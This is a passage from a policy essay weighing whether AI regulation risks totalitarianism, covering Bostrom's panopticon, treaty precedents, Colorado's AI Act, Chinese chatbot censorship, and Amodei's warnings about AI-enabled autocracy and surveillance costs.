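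- human motives vary so widely that a few people would cause destruction even at great cost to themselves.

Humanity could respond by holding back dangerous technologies, changing people's motives, policing well enough to stop crimes before they happen, or governing globally. Bostrom concluded that only much stronger policing and global governance would protect against whatever dangerous technology was invented next.

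To show how far the policing might have to go, Bostrom described a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone would wear a tag with cameras and microphones around the neck. AI would interpret the recordings in real time and pass anything suspicious to a human officer, who could contact the wearer or send a response team. He calculated that if the cost fell to about $140 a person each year, the system could cover the whole world for less than 1 per cent of global output.

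The price has become more plausible since then. Dwarkesh Patel, host of the Dwarkesh Podcast, assumes in *I'm glad the Anthropic fight is happening now* (2026) that an AI model can monitor a camera by inspecting one image every ten seconds. He puts each image at 1,000 tokens (the units of text or image data for which AI companies charge) and the price at 10 cents per million tokens. That comes to about $315 a year per camera. Patel expects AI of a given ability to become ten times cheaper each year. At that rate, monitoring a camera for every person would cost about $32 per person a year by 2027. The tags, the network and the human officers would cost extra.

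Thiel is right about what Bostrom thinks a vulnerable world would need, but wrong to treat it as a recommendation. Bostrom argued only that it would be unreasonable to feel confident that the vulnerable world hypothesis was false, and he warned that a state that builds the machinery of "turnkey totalitarianism" takes a risk even if nobody intends to use it. Chip controls belong to the mildest of his four responses, which is to hold back one technology. They would turn into the policing he describes only if dangerous AI became as easy to make as his imaginary glass-and-battery bomb, so it matters a lot how fast the number of chips required falls.

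### Caplan's odds

In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom's book, the economist Bryan Caplan guessed that there was a 5 per cent chance of a totalitarian world government arising within the next thousand years and lasting for at least another thousand. He put the chance at 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries did not fall, and at 25 per cent if it fell to one.

These figures are guesses, as Caplan said, but the gap between them reflects a historical argument. Totalitarian states in the twentieth century had to compete with richer and freer neighbours, and their subjects and officials could see that other people lived better. A world state would have no such neighbours. An inspection treaty would leave almost 200 countries in place, so the danger depends mostly on whether the treaty would lead them to merge or to obey a single power. Caplan's low figure assumes that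 the number of countries does not fall, so it can't be used to estimate how likely that is.

Caplan also anticipated part of Thiel's argument. He thought extreme pessimism about the environment might become the excuse for a totalitarian movement, since people had often adopted intolerable remedies for problems they could have lived with. But he granted that if humanity were truly doomed without drastic action, a small chance of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil. MIRI's leaders could therefore agree with Caplan's 25 per cent estimate and still want their treaty, while a reader who thinks AI is an ordinary technology should not tolerate even a 1 per cent risk.

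### How powers grow

In "The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope" (2003), the American law professor Eugene Volokh described several ways one decision can make a worse one more likely. An early step may make a later one easier, as a gun register makes it easier to confiscate guns. People may break a mild law so often that legislators pass a harsher one to enforce it. Voters may come to think a practice is acceptable because the law already allows it, or they may overlook a series of changes that are each too small to fight over.

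New York City began registering rifles and shotguns in 1967, and when it banned some of them in 1991, the police could use the register to write to the owners. Canada set up a similar register in the 1990s, but Parliament abolished it in 2012 and ordered the records destroyed.

All of Volokh's mechanisms could affect chip controls. A list of chip owners would make later searches easier, and a working off-switch would make it easy to punish a company for something unrelated to safety. Evasion would become easier as the number of chips needed fell. Legislators can reduce these dangers in the original law, for instance by making the rules expire unless renewed, or by permitting only the kind of off-switch Buterin prefers, which halts everyone's chips at once.

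In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs argued that the American government grew during the world wars and the Depression and shrank afterwards, but never to the size it would otherwise have had. Each crisis left behind laws, agencies and a public more used to them. For example, Franklin Roosevelt closed the country's banks in 1933 under a 1917 law restricting trade with wartime enemies. This pattern supports Thiel's claim that fear expands government, though *Reason* points out that Thiel doesn't cite Higgs. The pattern also allows for governments to give up many of their emergency powers, as the United States did when it ended press censorship in 1945 and most rationing soon after.

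Higgs and Volokh both described governments that already had courts, police and taxes. Their work is good evidence that AI rules could give the US or Chinese government more power than intended. It is much weaker evidence that they would lead to a world government, because states would first have to give up their armies and their right to leave it.

### Patel's loaded bazooka

Patel worries about an ordinary national government, and his argument doesn't depend on a slippery slope. He argues that the terms safety advocates want to put into law, such as "catastrophic risk" and "threats to national security", are so vague that a future despot could abuse them as written. He says such a law would hand a power-hungry leader "a fully loaded bazooka". Officials could call a model deceptive for telling users that a tariff policy is misguided. They could treat a model that refuses to help with mass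 surveillance as a threat to national security, and one that refuses government orders on moral grounds as dangerously autonomous.

He cites the Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic, in which officials threatened the company with a 2018 law meant to keep Chinese components out of military equipment and with the Korean War-era Defense Production Act. Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* recounts another case within months of that dispute, in which the government used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide after officials learned of a way around one model's safeguards.

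These cases show that American officials will stretch a law to pressure an AI company. They could do so without any law written for AI, so a new law would change less than Patel suggests. A licensing law would still add one important power, because the government could withhold its approval while a company lost customers. Under existing laws, the government must act against the company and defend the action in court.

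Some laws define their terms more precisely than others. California's 2025 law on frontier models counts a risk as catastrophic only if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also do so in one of a few listed ways, such as helping to make a biological weapon. An official could hardly apply that definition to an opinion about tariffs. One of the listed ways, a model evading the control of its developer or user, resembles Patel's example of a model that refuses orders, but such a model would still have to meet the threshold for deaths or damage. The EU's AI Act is much looser, since its definition of "systemic risk" extends to negative effects on "society as a whole". Patel's objection is therefore weak against the best-drafted laws, though strong against some others.

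In March 2026, Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who has long called for government oversight of AI, responded to a related charge that people who wanted government control had no right to complain when they got it. He compared his position to supporting a fire chief's power to close streets in an emergency while objecting if the chief closes them to collect bribes. This answers the charge of hypocrisy, but Patel would still ask how to prevent such abuses of power.

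Patel would instead ban specific harmful uses, such as cyberattacks, and restrict what the government itself may do with AI. He admits that some regulation is probably inevitable and that coordination could reduce real risks. He also says he doesn't know how to design a regulator that a government wouldn't be tempted to abuse. A ban on harmful uses would also do little about an AI that escaped its developer's control during training, before anybody had used it.

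Patel's argument depends on many companies staying close to the frontier. He concedes that if one company gained an insurmountable lead and could take over the world, it should not remain in private hands. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that a world of many powerful AIs is safe either. In *Pick Your Poison*, from The Cognitive Revolution, he compares it with a world dominated by a single AI and argues for slowing frontier development. If he is right, keeping AI in many hands protects people from a despot but exposes them to other dangers, so a weak regulator is not necessarily the cautious choice.

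### Near copies

A commenter in an online discussion of Plan A argued that, even with careful drafting, every plan that controls AI without concentrating power has a nearly identical alternative that controls AI just as well and gives more power to the people who carry it out. Those people would rationally choose the alternative. The commenter's example was Plan A without its privacy rule, which China, for instance, would have no reason to insist on keeping.

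Officials who would gain power by changing a system do not always manage to change it. American presidents would presumably have more power under the same constitution without the Bill of Rights, yet the Bill of Rights has lasted since 1791. Officials' preferences matter only if nobody can stop them, and often somebody can, because the people who carry out a plan are rivals who each prefer a different version. The United States would like a version of Plan A in which only China's chips had an off-switch, and China would like the reverse, so each has good reason to defend the original.

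The privacy rule lacks this protection. Security services in both countries would gain by reading their own citizens' questions, and neither government would lose much if the other did the same. The users would lose, but they do not negotiate the treaty. So the argument is strongest where the governments that run a plan all want the same change and outsiders would be harmed by it. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 partly fits this pattern. Five states kept their nuclear weapons and promised to negotiate disarmament, but all five still have them more than fifty years later. The other states gave up the right to acquire any.

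Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, replied that concentration of power comes in degrees, and that a group of several governments, some of them real democracies, would be far better than one global dictator. He granted that governments might later switch to a more authoritarian version of Plan A, as they might under any other plan. He argued that the plan would give more companies in more countries leading models and let the public see more of how developers train them. The commenter accepted that an alert public could in principle insist on the safer version, but was very pessimistic that voters would do so.

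Kokotajlo's reply answers people who prefer an unregulated race well, because a race also produces winners who intend something very similar. It is a weaker defence of the privacy rule, because the public learns little about who reads its messages when developers publish how they train their models. Another participant suggested that European governments would want AI services that no other government could read, and that companies might sell the same privacy to ordinary customers. A critic of the plan doubted that such services would be open to foreigners.

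### Inspectors without a government

The world has already been through one period of the fear Thiel describes. The Hoover interview includes a clip from *One World or None*, a 1946 film about the atomic bomb. That same year the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would have owned or managed every dangerous atomic activity in the world and punished violators, with no state able to veto the punishment. This authority would have been close to the body Thiel fears. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the Americans would have kept their bombs until the system was working, and the plan failed. Fear of Armageddon led to the proposal, but it did not overcome the two governments' distrust of each other.

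The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a much weaker body, followed in 1957 and now inspects nuclear sites in most countries. Its inspectors count nuclear material, install cameras and seal containers, but they can't arrest anyone or shut down a reactor. When a government obstructs them, the agency can report it to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb three years later.

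The agency's powers did grow. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, and in 1997 the agency adopted a stronger agreement that let them visit undeclared places. This is Volokh's mechanism, in which a mild rule fails and a stronger one replaces it. But each country could decide whether to accept the new agreement, and Brazil and Egypt have not accepted it.

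The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which began work in 1997, had more success. By 2023 its inspectors had verified the destruction of all the stockpiles that member states had declared, more than 70,000 tonnes. Members may demand a surprise inspection of another member, but none ever has. Powerful states have controlled the organisation more than it has controlled them. In 2002 the United States campaigned successfully to remove its director-general.

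Katja Grace, an AI researcher, argued in her essay "Let's Think About Slowing Down AI" (2022) that restraint often needs no world body. Scientists paused some genetic engineering experiments in the 1970s and then agreed on safety rules. Countries have mostly avoided cloning people or altering their descendants' genes, largely without coordinating, even though doing either might give a country an advantage. Grace's examples show that slowing a technology does not require totalitarianism. However, companies have more money at stake in AI than they have ever had in human cloning.

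These precedents are most reassuring for people who want modest controls. The IAEA and the chemical weapons inspectors could remain weak because the world survived when countries cheated, as North Korea did with nuclear weapons and Syria with chemical ones. People who think a single secret training run could kill everyone can't accept that failure rate. MIRI's draft gives inspectors much faster access than the IAEA has and lets officials tighten the limits before governments vote, and Plan A lets each of two governments halt the other's AI. No arms-control body has held powers like these, so the good record of existing bodies is weak evidence of how such powers would be used.

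## Are rules on what AI says a form of thought control?

Opponents of AI regulation often bring up Orwell when they discuss rules on what an AI system may tell its users. In November 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, said on the podcast of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that the danger from AI looked less like *The Terminator* than like *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. He considered "woke AI" too trivial a name for the problem and preferred "Orwellian AI", which "rewrites history in real time to serve a current political agenda" (DeSoto, *Trump Tech Czar Says AI's Danger More Like Orwell's '1984' Than 'Terminator'*).

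Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the firm, had made a similar argument in December 2024, in an interview with the news site The Free Press. He expected AI to become "the control layer for everything", including schools, hospitals and government. If that AI were politically controlled, UnHerd reports him saying, the result would be a "hyper-Orwellian, China-style, social credit system nightmare". (China's actual social credit system consists mostly of court blacklists and records of companies' compliance, not of an AI that scores everyone.)

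Later that month the Republican staff of the House Judiciary Committee published *Censorship's Next Frontier*, which accused the Biden administration of pressing AI companies to reduce "harmful and biased outputs", funding research on tools for moderating online content, and cooperating with foreign regulators who wanted similar things. Much of the pressure it described came through official guidance and voluntary commitments, which carry no penalty. That is evidence of influence rather than compulsion, though a company that expects new regulation may not feel free to refuse.

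The three accounts differ in detail, but they fit together into one mechanism:

1. A law makes developers liable when their models' outputs disadvantage some group.
2. Developers adjust their models to avoid lawsuits, and the adjustments spread to answers about history and politics.
3. People come to rely on a few AI systems for most of their information, so the adjusted answers crowd out other sources.
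4. Whoever controls the law can then shape what the public believes.

Andreessen conceded that the worst of this had not happened yet, so his warning is a prediction. Sacks spoke as if it had begun, and he blamed the states. According to MeriTalk, he had already said on another podcast that a "regulatory frenzy" in the states was encouraging "woke AI", and named California and Colorado. The Californian law that MeriTalk describes requires large developers to report on their safety measures, so the argument depends mainly on Colorado's law.

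### Slanted answers without a law

Andreessen's best-known example is Google's Gemini, which produced pictures of a black George Washington in February 2024, before Colorado's governor signed the state's AI law that May. Andreessen blamed the companies' staff, saying that AI companies "were born as censorship machines". In a 2024 study, David Rozado, a researcher in New Zealand, gave 11 political questionnaires to 24 language models. Most of the models that developers had tuned for conversation gave left-of-centre answers, while the untuned versions showed no clear leaning. This suggests that tuning introduced the slant, though people rarely use questionnaires when they talk to chatbots.

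So developers can slant a model's answers, and have done so when no law required it. This supports the second step of the mechanism but weakens the first, because repealing the liability laws would not make the answers neutral. Google was also widely ridiculed and within days stopped Gemini from drawing people, whereas nobody in Orwell's Oceania could have ridiculed the Ministry of Truth.

Sacks had earlier used "Orwellian" to describe a world ruled by one model or faction, which he thought the United States was avoiding because five companies were competing (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*). Competition protects people against one company's slant because they can switch to a rival, but it protects them much less against a law that binds every company. The case against Colorado therefore depends on what its law required.

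### Colorado's law

The Colorado AI Act (Colorado General Assembly, *Senate Bill 24-205*, 2024) covered "high-risk" systems, meaning those that make, or play a substantial part in making, a decision about a person's education, job, loan, insurance, housing, health care, legal services or essential government services. Developers of these systems and businesses that used them had to take "reasonable care" to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which the Act defined as unlawful treatment or impact that disfavours people because of their race, sex, age, religion or a similar trait. Businesses also had to assess their systems every year and tell people that an AI was involved. If the decision went against someone, the business had to explain why, let them correct wrong data and offer an appeal.

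The Act did not require chatbots to give a particular account of history, but when the Justice Department (2026) joined a lawsuit against it, a department official said that such laws "force AI models to produce false results". To see what that might mean, suppose an AI screens 500 men and 500 women for a job and recommends 150 of the men (30 per cent) and 90 of the women (18 per cent). The women's rate is 0.6 of the men's, and under a rule of thumb that US agencies adopted in 1978, anything below 0.8 is evidence of discrimination. The employer can defend the system by showing that its scores predict who does the job well, but may still lose if an equally good method would leave a smaller gap.

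A nervous employer might avoid making that argument and choose a less accurate system that meets the 0.8 threshold. This is a real drawback and the strongest version of the Justice Department's complaint. But the employer would be changing how it picks staff, not telling the public something untrue. Federal law has also forbidden employers since 1991 to adjust test scores by race or sex, so they could not lawfully use the crudest method of reaching 0.8.

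Sacks's argument depends on the change spreading from hiring software to the chatbot that everyone uses. This could happen because developers often sell one general model for many purposes. If a recruitment company licensed such a model to rank applicants, its maker could fall under the Act. However, the duty covered only "intended and contracted uses", and developers can adjust a model for one customer without changing it for the rest. A developer might still choose to retrain the whole model, but the Act gave it little reason to.

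One clause did mention the content of chatbots' answers. It exempted a system that answers questions in ordinary language, provided its terms of use banned "discriminatory or harmful" content, words the Act did not define. The clause made almost no legal difference, because the exemption lapsed if the chatbot played a substantial part in a decision about something such as a person's job or loan, and a chatbot that played no such part was not high-risk to begin with. Read alone, though, the clause looks like a state offering legal protection to companies that police speech, and a cautious lawyer might have told a company to adopt the ban just in case. The only duty that clearly applied to ordinary chatbots was to tell users that they were talking to an AI, unless that was obvious.

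Only the state's attorney general could enforce the Act, in court and mainly through fines on businesses. Under one clause, the Act imposed no duty that would infringe free speech, but such clauses are weak protection because a company has to go to court to find out what they exempt.

Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued Colorado in April 2026 over the state's AI law. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* (2026) describes its claim that developing a model is an "expressive act", which the state may not force a company to alter. xAI cited a 2023 Supreme Court ruling that Colorado could not make a web designer create sites for same-sex weddings, and a 2024 opinion that treated social media companies' choices about their feeds as expression. These cases would strongly support xAI if Colorado had told it what Grok must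 say about race, but they are much less relevant to a score on a mortgage application. American courts have applied discrimination law to employers' tests since 1971 without treating the tests as speech. In the 2024 case, Justice Amy Coney Barrett doubted whether a company still expresses itself when it leaves the choices to an AI.

The Justice Department's legal claim was narrower than its rhetoric. The department objected that the Act held companies responsible for unintentional differences between groups and exempted systems meant to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". That exemption favoured one side of a political dispute, and a court might well have found it unconstitutional. But treating applicants unequally is a different wrong from making people believe falsehoods.

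### How Colorado gave way

According to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, the governor who signed the Colorado AI Act and the attorney general who would enforce it both had reservations about it, and legislators delayed its start from February to June 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* reports that after xAI sued, Colorado joined the company and the Justice Department in asking the court to suspend the case's deadlines. A magistrate judge shielded companies from penalties in the meantime.

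In May 2026 the governor signed a replacement, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027. It drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, leaving that to older civil rights laws, but keeps provisions on notices, records, data correction and human review. It expressly excludes search and content moderation. Chatbots are now exempt if they are not intended for decisions about matters such as jobs and loans and their terms of use forbid using their output for such decisions. The new law also removes the phrase "discriminatory or harmful", which was the critics' best textual evidence. The legislature gave the attorney general's office $46,190 to carry out the law and assumed the work would need two-fifths of one employee.

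In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, submitted in October 2026 on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asked Colorado for twelve more months to comply and an estimate of the costs. Businesses facing a new rule ordinarily make such complaints. The letter also covers a separate Colorado law on conversational AI, passed in 2026, which is more relevant to concerns about state control of chatbots.

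The comparison with *Nineteen Eighty-Four* fails as a description of Colorado's Act. The Act covered decisions about people and barely touched what AI systems tell them. A company could challenge it in court, and elected officials dropped its central duty before it had been put into practice. As a prediction, the comparison is not absurd, because legislators could one day extend liability from decisions to answers. Colorado's legislators moved in the other direction when they rewrote the Act, though under pressure from the federal government and a very rich litigant.

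### What control of AI speech looks like in China

China's government regulates what chatbots say through its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. The measures require AI services to uphold "core socialist values". They also ban content that incites people to subvert state power, overthrow the socialist system or harm national unity. A provider that finds illegal content must stop it, retrain the model and report to the authorities. It must also act against users who break the law and report them. The rules cover only services offered to the public in mainland China, so a company can build a model for export or for its own use without following them.

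Companies whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register before they launch. A technical standard from February 2024 describes the assessment. A developer writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, eight of which concern socialist values, and reviewers must find at least 90 per cent of the sampled answers acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions sampled from a set that it should not answer. It may refuse no more than 5 per cent of those sampled from another set that it should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history and national heroes. This last requirement most resembles Orwell's fiction, because a model that simply refused to discuss politics would fail. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials of the internet regulator were also questioning companies'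 models themselves, often about politics and Xi Jinping.

Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu measured political censorship in Chinese models in a 2026 study. They asked models from China and elsewhere 145 political questions about China. DeepSeek's model refused 36 per cent and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 per cent, while OpenAI's and Meta's refused fewer than 3 per cent. The Chinese models also gave shorter and less accurate answers. Training on text from a censored internet could explain some of this, but the gap remained when the researchers asked in English, which suggests deliberate adjustment as well.

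Tests designed to provoke refusals give higher figures. In one such test in January 2025, the security company Promptfoo gave DeepSeek's R1 model 1,360 questions on topics that the Chinese government considers sensitive, and the model refused about 85 per cent of them. This indicates how firm the censorship is on forbidden subjects, but not how often an ordinary user encounters it.

The Chinese measures also tell providers to prevent discrimination by ethnicity, sex, age and other traits, much as Colorado's Act did. But Chinese control of AI speech comes from other sources, namely the list of forbidden political ideas, the approval needed before release, and the absence of any independent court that could overrule the regulator. Colorado's Act had none of these, so the similar clauses do not prove that the two governments think alike. The comparison would become serious if an American government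 started to judge models by their political answers.

### The order on "woke AI"

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and neutral. Models must be truthful when people ask for facts or analysis, and must acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. To keep models neutral, developers must not deliberately build in "partisan or ideological judgments" unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. The order's only named example of an ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion, which it describes as including ideas such as systemic racism and unconscious bias. A company that breaks these terms can lose its contract and have to pay for removing its model.

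Truthfulness and neutrality are reasonable requirements for a model that helps officials write reports, and Gemini's pictures show that the worry had some basis. But somebody has to decide which answers are neutral, and under the order that person works for the president. Sacks had defined Orwellian AI as serving the agenda of "the people who are in power", a group that by then included him. Jim Secreto, who had worked in Biden's Commerce Department, told the Associated Press that the government was using contracts as leverage, which was a softer method than China's but would still push companies to censor themselves. Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, urged the companies to resist.

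Defenders reply that the order governs only what the government buys. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, pointed out that the order does not require or forbid any particular output. The order also states that the federal government should hesitate to regulate models sold to the public. The budget office's guidance of December 2025 relies largely on disclosure, such as documents describing the model and the rules for its use. A government may reasonably specify how the tools it buys should work, as a school may choose its textbooks.

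American law makes a similar distinction. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991) the Supreme Court let the government limit what doctors said about abortion within a programme it paid for. In 2013 it struck down a rule that required charities to adopt the government's view on prostitution to receive funding, because the rule also governed what they said outside the funded work. On that reasoning the order is lawful as long as a company can sell the government one version of a model and the public another. This is technically easy, since developers can change much of a model's behaviour with written instructions given to it before each conversation. The purchasing argument therefore refutes the claim that the order resembles Chinese censorship.

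It does less to answer the claim about pressure. In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic offered their services to federal agencies for one dollar for a year, which suggests that the government's goodwill was worth far more to them than the fee. Such a company may find it simpler to offer everyone one cautious model than to make two. Colorado's critics feared this kind of spillover, and it is no less likely when the demand comes from a buyer.

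Other officials have gone beyond purchasing. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, a Republican, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because some of their chatbots had placed Trump last when asked to rank recent presidents on antisemitism. Bailey suggested that the answers might amount to deceptive business practices and demanded internal records on how the companies chose the answers. His complaint was about an opinion of the president given by chatbots offered to the general public. The letters did not order anyone to change an answer, and the companies could have fought them in court, but an attorney general can send such letters with very little effort.

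## Could AI replace the people a dictator depends on?

Supporters of regulation make a tool claim of their own. It starts from a weakness that every dictator has had:

1. A ruler needs soldiers, police and officials to carry out orders.
2. These people can refuse, and sometimes they do.
3. AI could do their work without refusing.
4. A check on tyranny would therefore disappear unless the law put something in its place.

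History supports the first two premises well. The third is a forecast that has partly come true, because AI can already do much of the reading that secret police do but little of a soldier's work. The fourth follows only if nothing else would restrain a ruler who had obedient machines.

### Soldiers who refuse

David Hume wrote in 1741 that a sultan could drive his subjects like animals but had to win over his own guards. Modern dictators have needed many more people. In 1989 the Stasi had about 91,000 full-time staff for 16 million East Germans, or about one for every 180 people. At that ratio, a secret police for the United States would need about 1.9 million staff.

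Officials can sometimes stop a coup by refusing to cooperate. When rebel troops put Wolfgang Kapp in power in Berlin in March 1920, senior civil servants ignored his orders, the central bank refused him money, and a general strike cut off the city's power. He gave up after four days. In August 1991, members of a KGB special unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the Soviet coup collapsed within a day.

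In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), Stephan and Chenoweth compared major resistance campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and violent ones 26 per cent. One of their explanations is that soldiers and police are more likely to disobey an order to shoot when the crowd is not shooting at them. Soldiers can make a difference without changing sides. In *Standing Idly by during the Revolution* (2016), Gates, Dahl and Nygård counted soldiers who merely stood by as defectors, and found that defection made a nonviolent campaign much more likely to succeed. Some of the causation may run the other way, because few soldiers want to keep defending a ruler who is already losing.

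Researchers still disagree about exactly how nonviolence affects defection. *Disaggregating Defection* (2025) describes the evidence that nonviolence causes defection as limited and mixed, and finds an effect only on certain kinds of disloyalty.

Ordinary workers can refuse too. Erica Chenoweth told Harvard's Belfer Center that the great majority of successful nonviolent movements went well beyond marches, using strikes, boycotts and other refusals to cooperate, such as not paying taxes. If AI did most of a country's work, a general strike would hurt its ruler much less than one hurt Kapp.

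Dictators know that their own forces may turn on them. Chin, Song and Wright (2022) point out in *Personalization of Power and Mass Uprisings in Dictatorships* that close supporters, not protesters, have toppled most dictators. A ruler who arms soldiers against a revolt also gives them the means to remove him. In 1958, Iraqi units under orders to help the king of Jordan marched on Baghdad instead and killed their own royal family.

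Rulers therefore give the important commands to relatives and members of their own tribe, who would lose everything if the regime fell. Saddam Hussein did this after the Gulf War, and his regime survived repeated uprisings before the American invasion of 2003. Dividing the forces also makes defection less likely. In research summarised by Peace Science Digest, the likelihood of defection in an average country was 76 per cent with minimally specialised security forces and 14 per cent with moderately specialised ones.

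Refusal is therefore an unreliable check. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The government removed him and sent the same troops in under other officers. Those troops did much of the shooting in a crackdown that killed at least several hundred people. Chin and colleagues quote a mercenary who served under a son of Muammar Gaddafi in Libya in 2011. He said that his unit would shoot three or four people at the front of a crowd, the rest would run away, and "it was very easy."

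Refusing to support a dictator does not always bring freedom, either. Egypt's army declined to save Hosni Mubarak in 2011, and two years later a general took power. In *Changing Sides Doesn't Always Make for Transformation* (Dawson College, 2017), Chenoweth doubted that the crowds had forced one part of the regime to turn against the other.

Chin and colleagues note, however, that officers chosen for loyalty may fight badly and gather poor intelligence, even if they can still disperse an unarmed crowd. AI could end this trade-off between loyalty and competence by giving a ruler forces that were both competent and unable to plot. This is a better reason for worry than the idea that machines lack a conscience, since dictators have usually found enough men willing to ignore their own.

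### Amodei's four tools

Dario Amodei developed the argument in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He said that present autocracies are limited by their need for people to carry out orders, and that an AI-enabled autocracy would not be. He had in mind AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, runs as millions of copies at once and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. He called it a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thought it might be only one or two years away.

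Amodei listed four tools that worried him most. The first was fully autonomous weapons, such as a swarm of millions or billions of drones that could defeat any army and follow every citizen. He also feared AI that could read all electronic communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so openly. The third was propaganda from a personal AI that gets to know someone and shapes their opinions over years. The last was a "virtual Bismarck" that he imagined advising a ruler on strategy and how to use the other three.

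The evidence for these is uneven. Drones already kill many people in Ukraine, but nobody has a swarm that could follow a whole population. AI can already read messages in bulk. On propaganda, Amodei cited people who have fallen in love with chatbots or developed delusions while using them, which shows that some people are vulnerable but not that most are. Hause Lin and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2025 that a short conversation with a chatbot moved likely Trump voters about four points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale. That could decide a close election, but it is far from what Amodei called "essentially brainwashing" most people.

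He ranked the Chinese Communist Party first among those who might misuse these tools, because it combines advanced AI with autocratic rule and a working surveillance state. How much AI has strengthened its control is a separate question. Democracies that lead in AI came second. Their laws and customs normally keep the army and intelligence services from acting against their own citizens, but AI tools need so few operators that a government could get around these safeguards. He compared democracies armed with these tools to an immune system, which protects the body but can also attack it. Undemocratic countries with large data centres came third, because their governments could seize the machines.

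Amodei put AI companies fourth, and admitted that this was awkward to say as the head of one. Companies have the models, the data centres and daily contact with many millions of users, but they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure. His ranking is open to question on his own premises, because he believes that whoever leads in AI may use it to build better AI and pull further ahead. If that is right, a company's staff would have the advantage first, and a government would have to find out before it could respond.

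Amodei also answered two arguments for being less worried. Some people trust nuclear weapons to deter a conqueror, but he thought powerful AI might find hidden submarines or interfere with the satellites that detect launches. A takeover by surveillance and propaganda might also never reach a point where a nuclear threat made sense. Others expect defences to improve along with the weapons. Amodei replied that only comparably powerful AI could provide those defences, so safety would depend on a balance of power between states. Even then, each state might be free to crush its own people, as the three superpowers do in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

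His first remedies are to refuse to sell China chips and to arm democracies with AI. He thinks democracies should use it for national defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He would ban mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home outright. Autonomous weapons and strategic advice have legitimate uses, so he asks for careful oversight, perhaps by branches of government other than the executive. He also wants an international taboo, under which the worst uses might count as crimes against humanity, and he wants AI companies to promise publicly not to stockpile weapons or use their products as propaganda.

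On weapons, his main fear was "too few fingers on the button". If an illegal order needs ten commanders, each with an 80 per cent chance of obeying, and they decide independently, the chance that all ten obey is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. If it needs only two, the chance is 64 per cent. Real officers watch one another, so the chance that all ten obey would be higher in practice, but a plotter would still much rather need two people than ten.

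Amodei's remedies conflict with each other, as he acknowledged. A government that receives powerful AI for defence has most of what it would need for repression, so his limits on democratic governments work only if somebody can enforce them. Anthropic sells AI to the American military and would benefit if Chinese competitors lacked chips, so Amodei has an interest in the first two remedies. The limits go against that interest, but Anthropic insisted on some of them in its 2026 dispute with the Pentagon.

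### What it would cost to watch every camera

The third premise is closest to being established for surveillance, because the cost can be calculated. In an interview reproduced by New Savanna (2026), a guest of the journalist Ezra Klein recalled reading that one American intelligence agency collected so much data each year that it would need eight million analysts to process it. The figure is from memory, but the problem is real, because the cost of collecting information fell long before the cost of understanding it.

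The cost of interpreting surveillance footage has fallen so far that Patel estimates AI could watch one camera for $315 a year. That assumes an image every ten seconds, which comes to 3.15 million images, or 3.15 billion tokens, a year. Watching the 100 million security cameras he assumed the United States has would cost $31.5 billion a year, compared with the roughly $100 billion the country spends annually on intelligence.

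People could never have watched 100 million cameras. If one guard could watch 20 screens, the job would need five million guards on duty at any moment. A guard who works 40 hours covers less than a quarter of the week, so the total would be about 21 million, or roughly one in eight American workers. At $40,000 each, their wages would come to $840 billion a year. Any of them could also tell the press, as the contractor Edward Snowden did in 2013.

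The table projects Patel's estimate nine months ahead, to December 2026, using both the tenfold yearly fall in price he expected and a slower fall. It then changes two of his other assumptions while keeping his original price.

| Assumption | Cost per camera each year | Cost for 100 million cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Patel's inputs, March 2026 | $315 | $31.5 billion |
| Price falls tenfold a year until December 2026 | $56 | $5.6 billion |
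| Price falls threefold a year until December 2026 | $138 | $13.8 billion |
| Original price, smaller images of 258 tokens | $81 | $8.1 billion |
| Original price, only the tenth of images in which something moves | $32 | $3.2 billion |

Small images would often be too coarse to identify a face, but skipping images in which nothing moves would lose little, and many cameras can already detect motion themselves. At a typical 2025 price of 40 cents per million output tokens, a 50-token description of every image would add another $6.3 billion to the cost.

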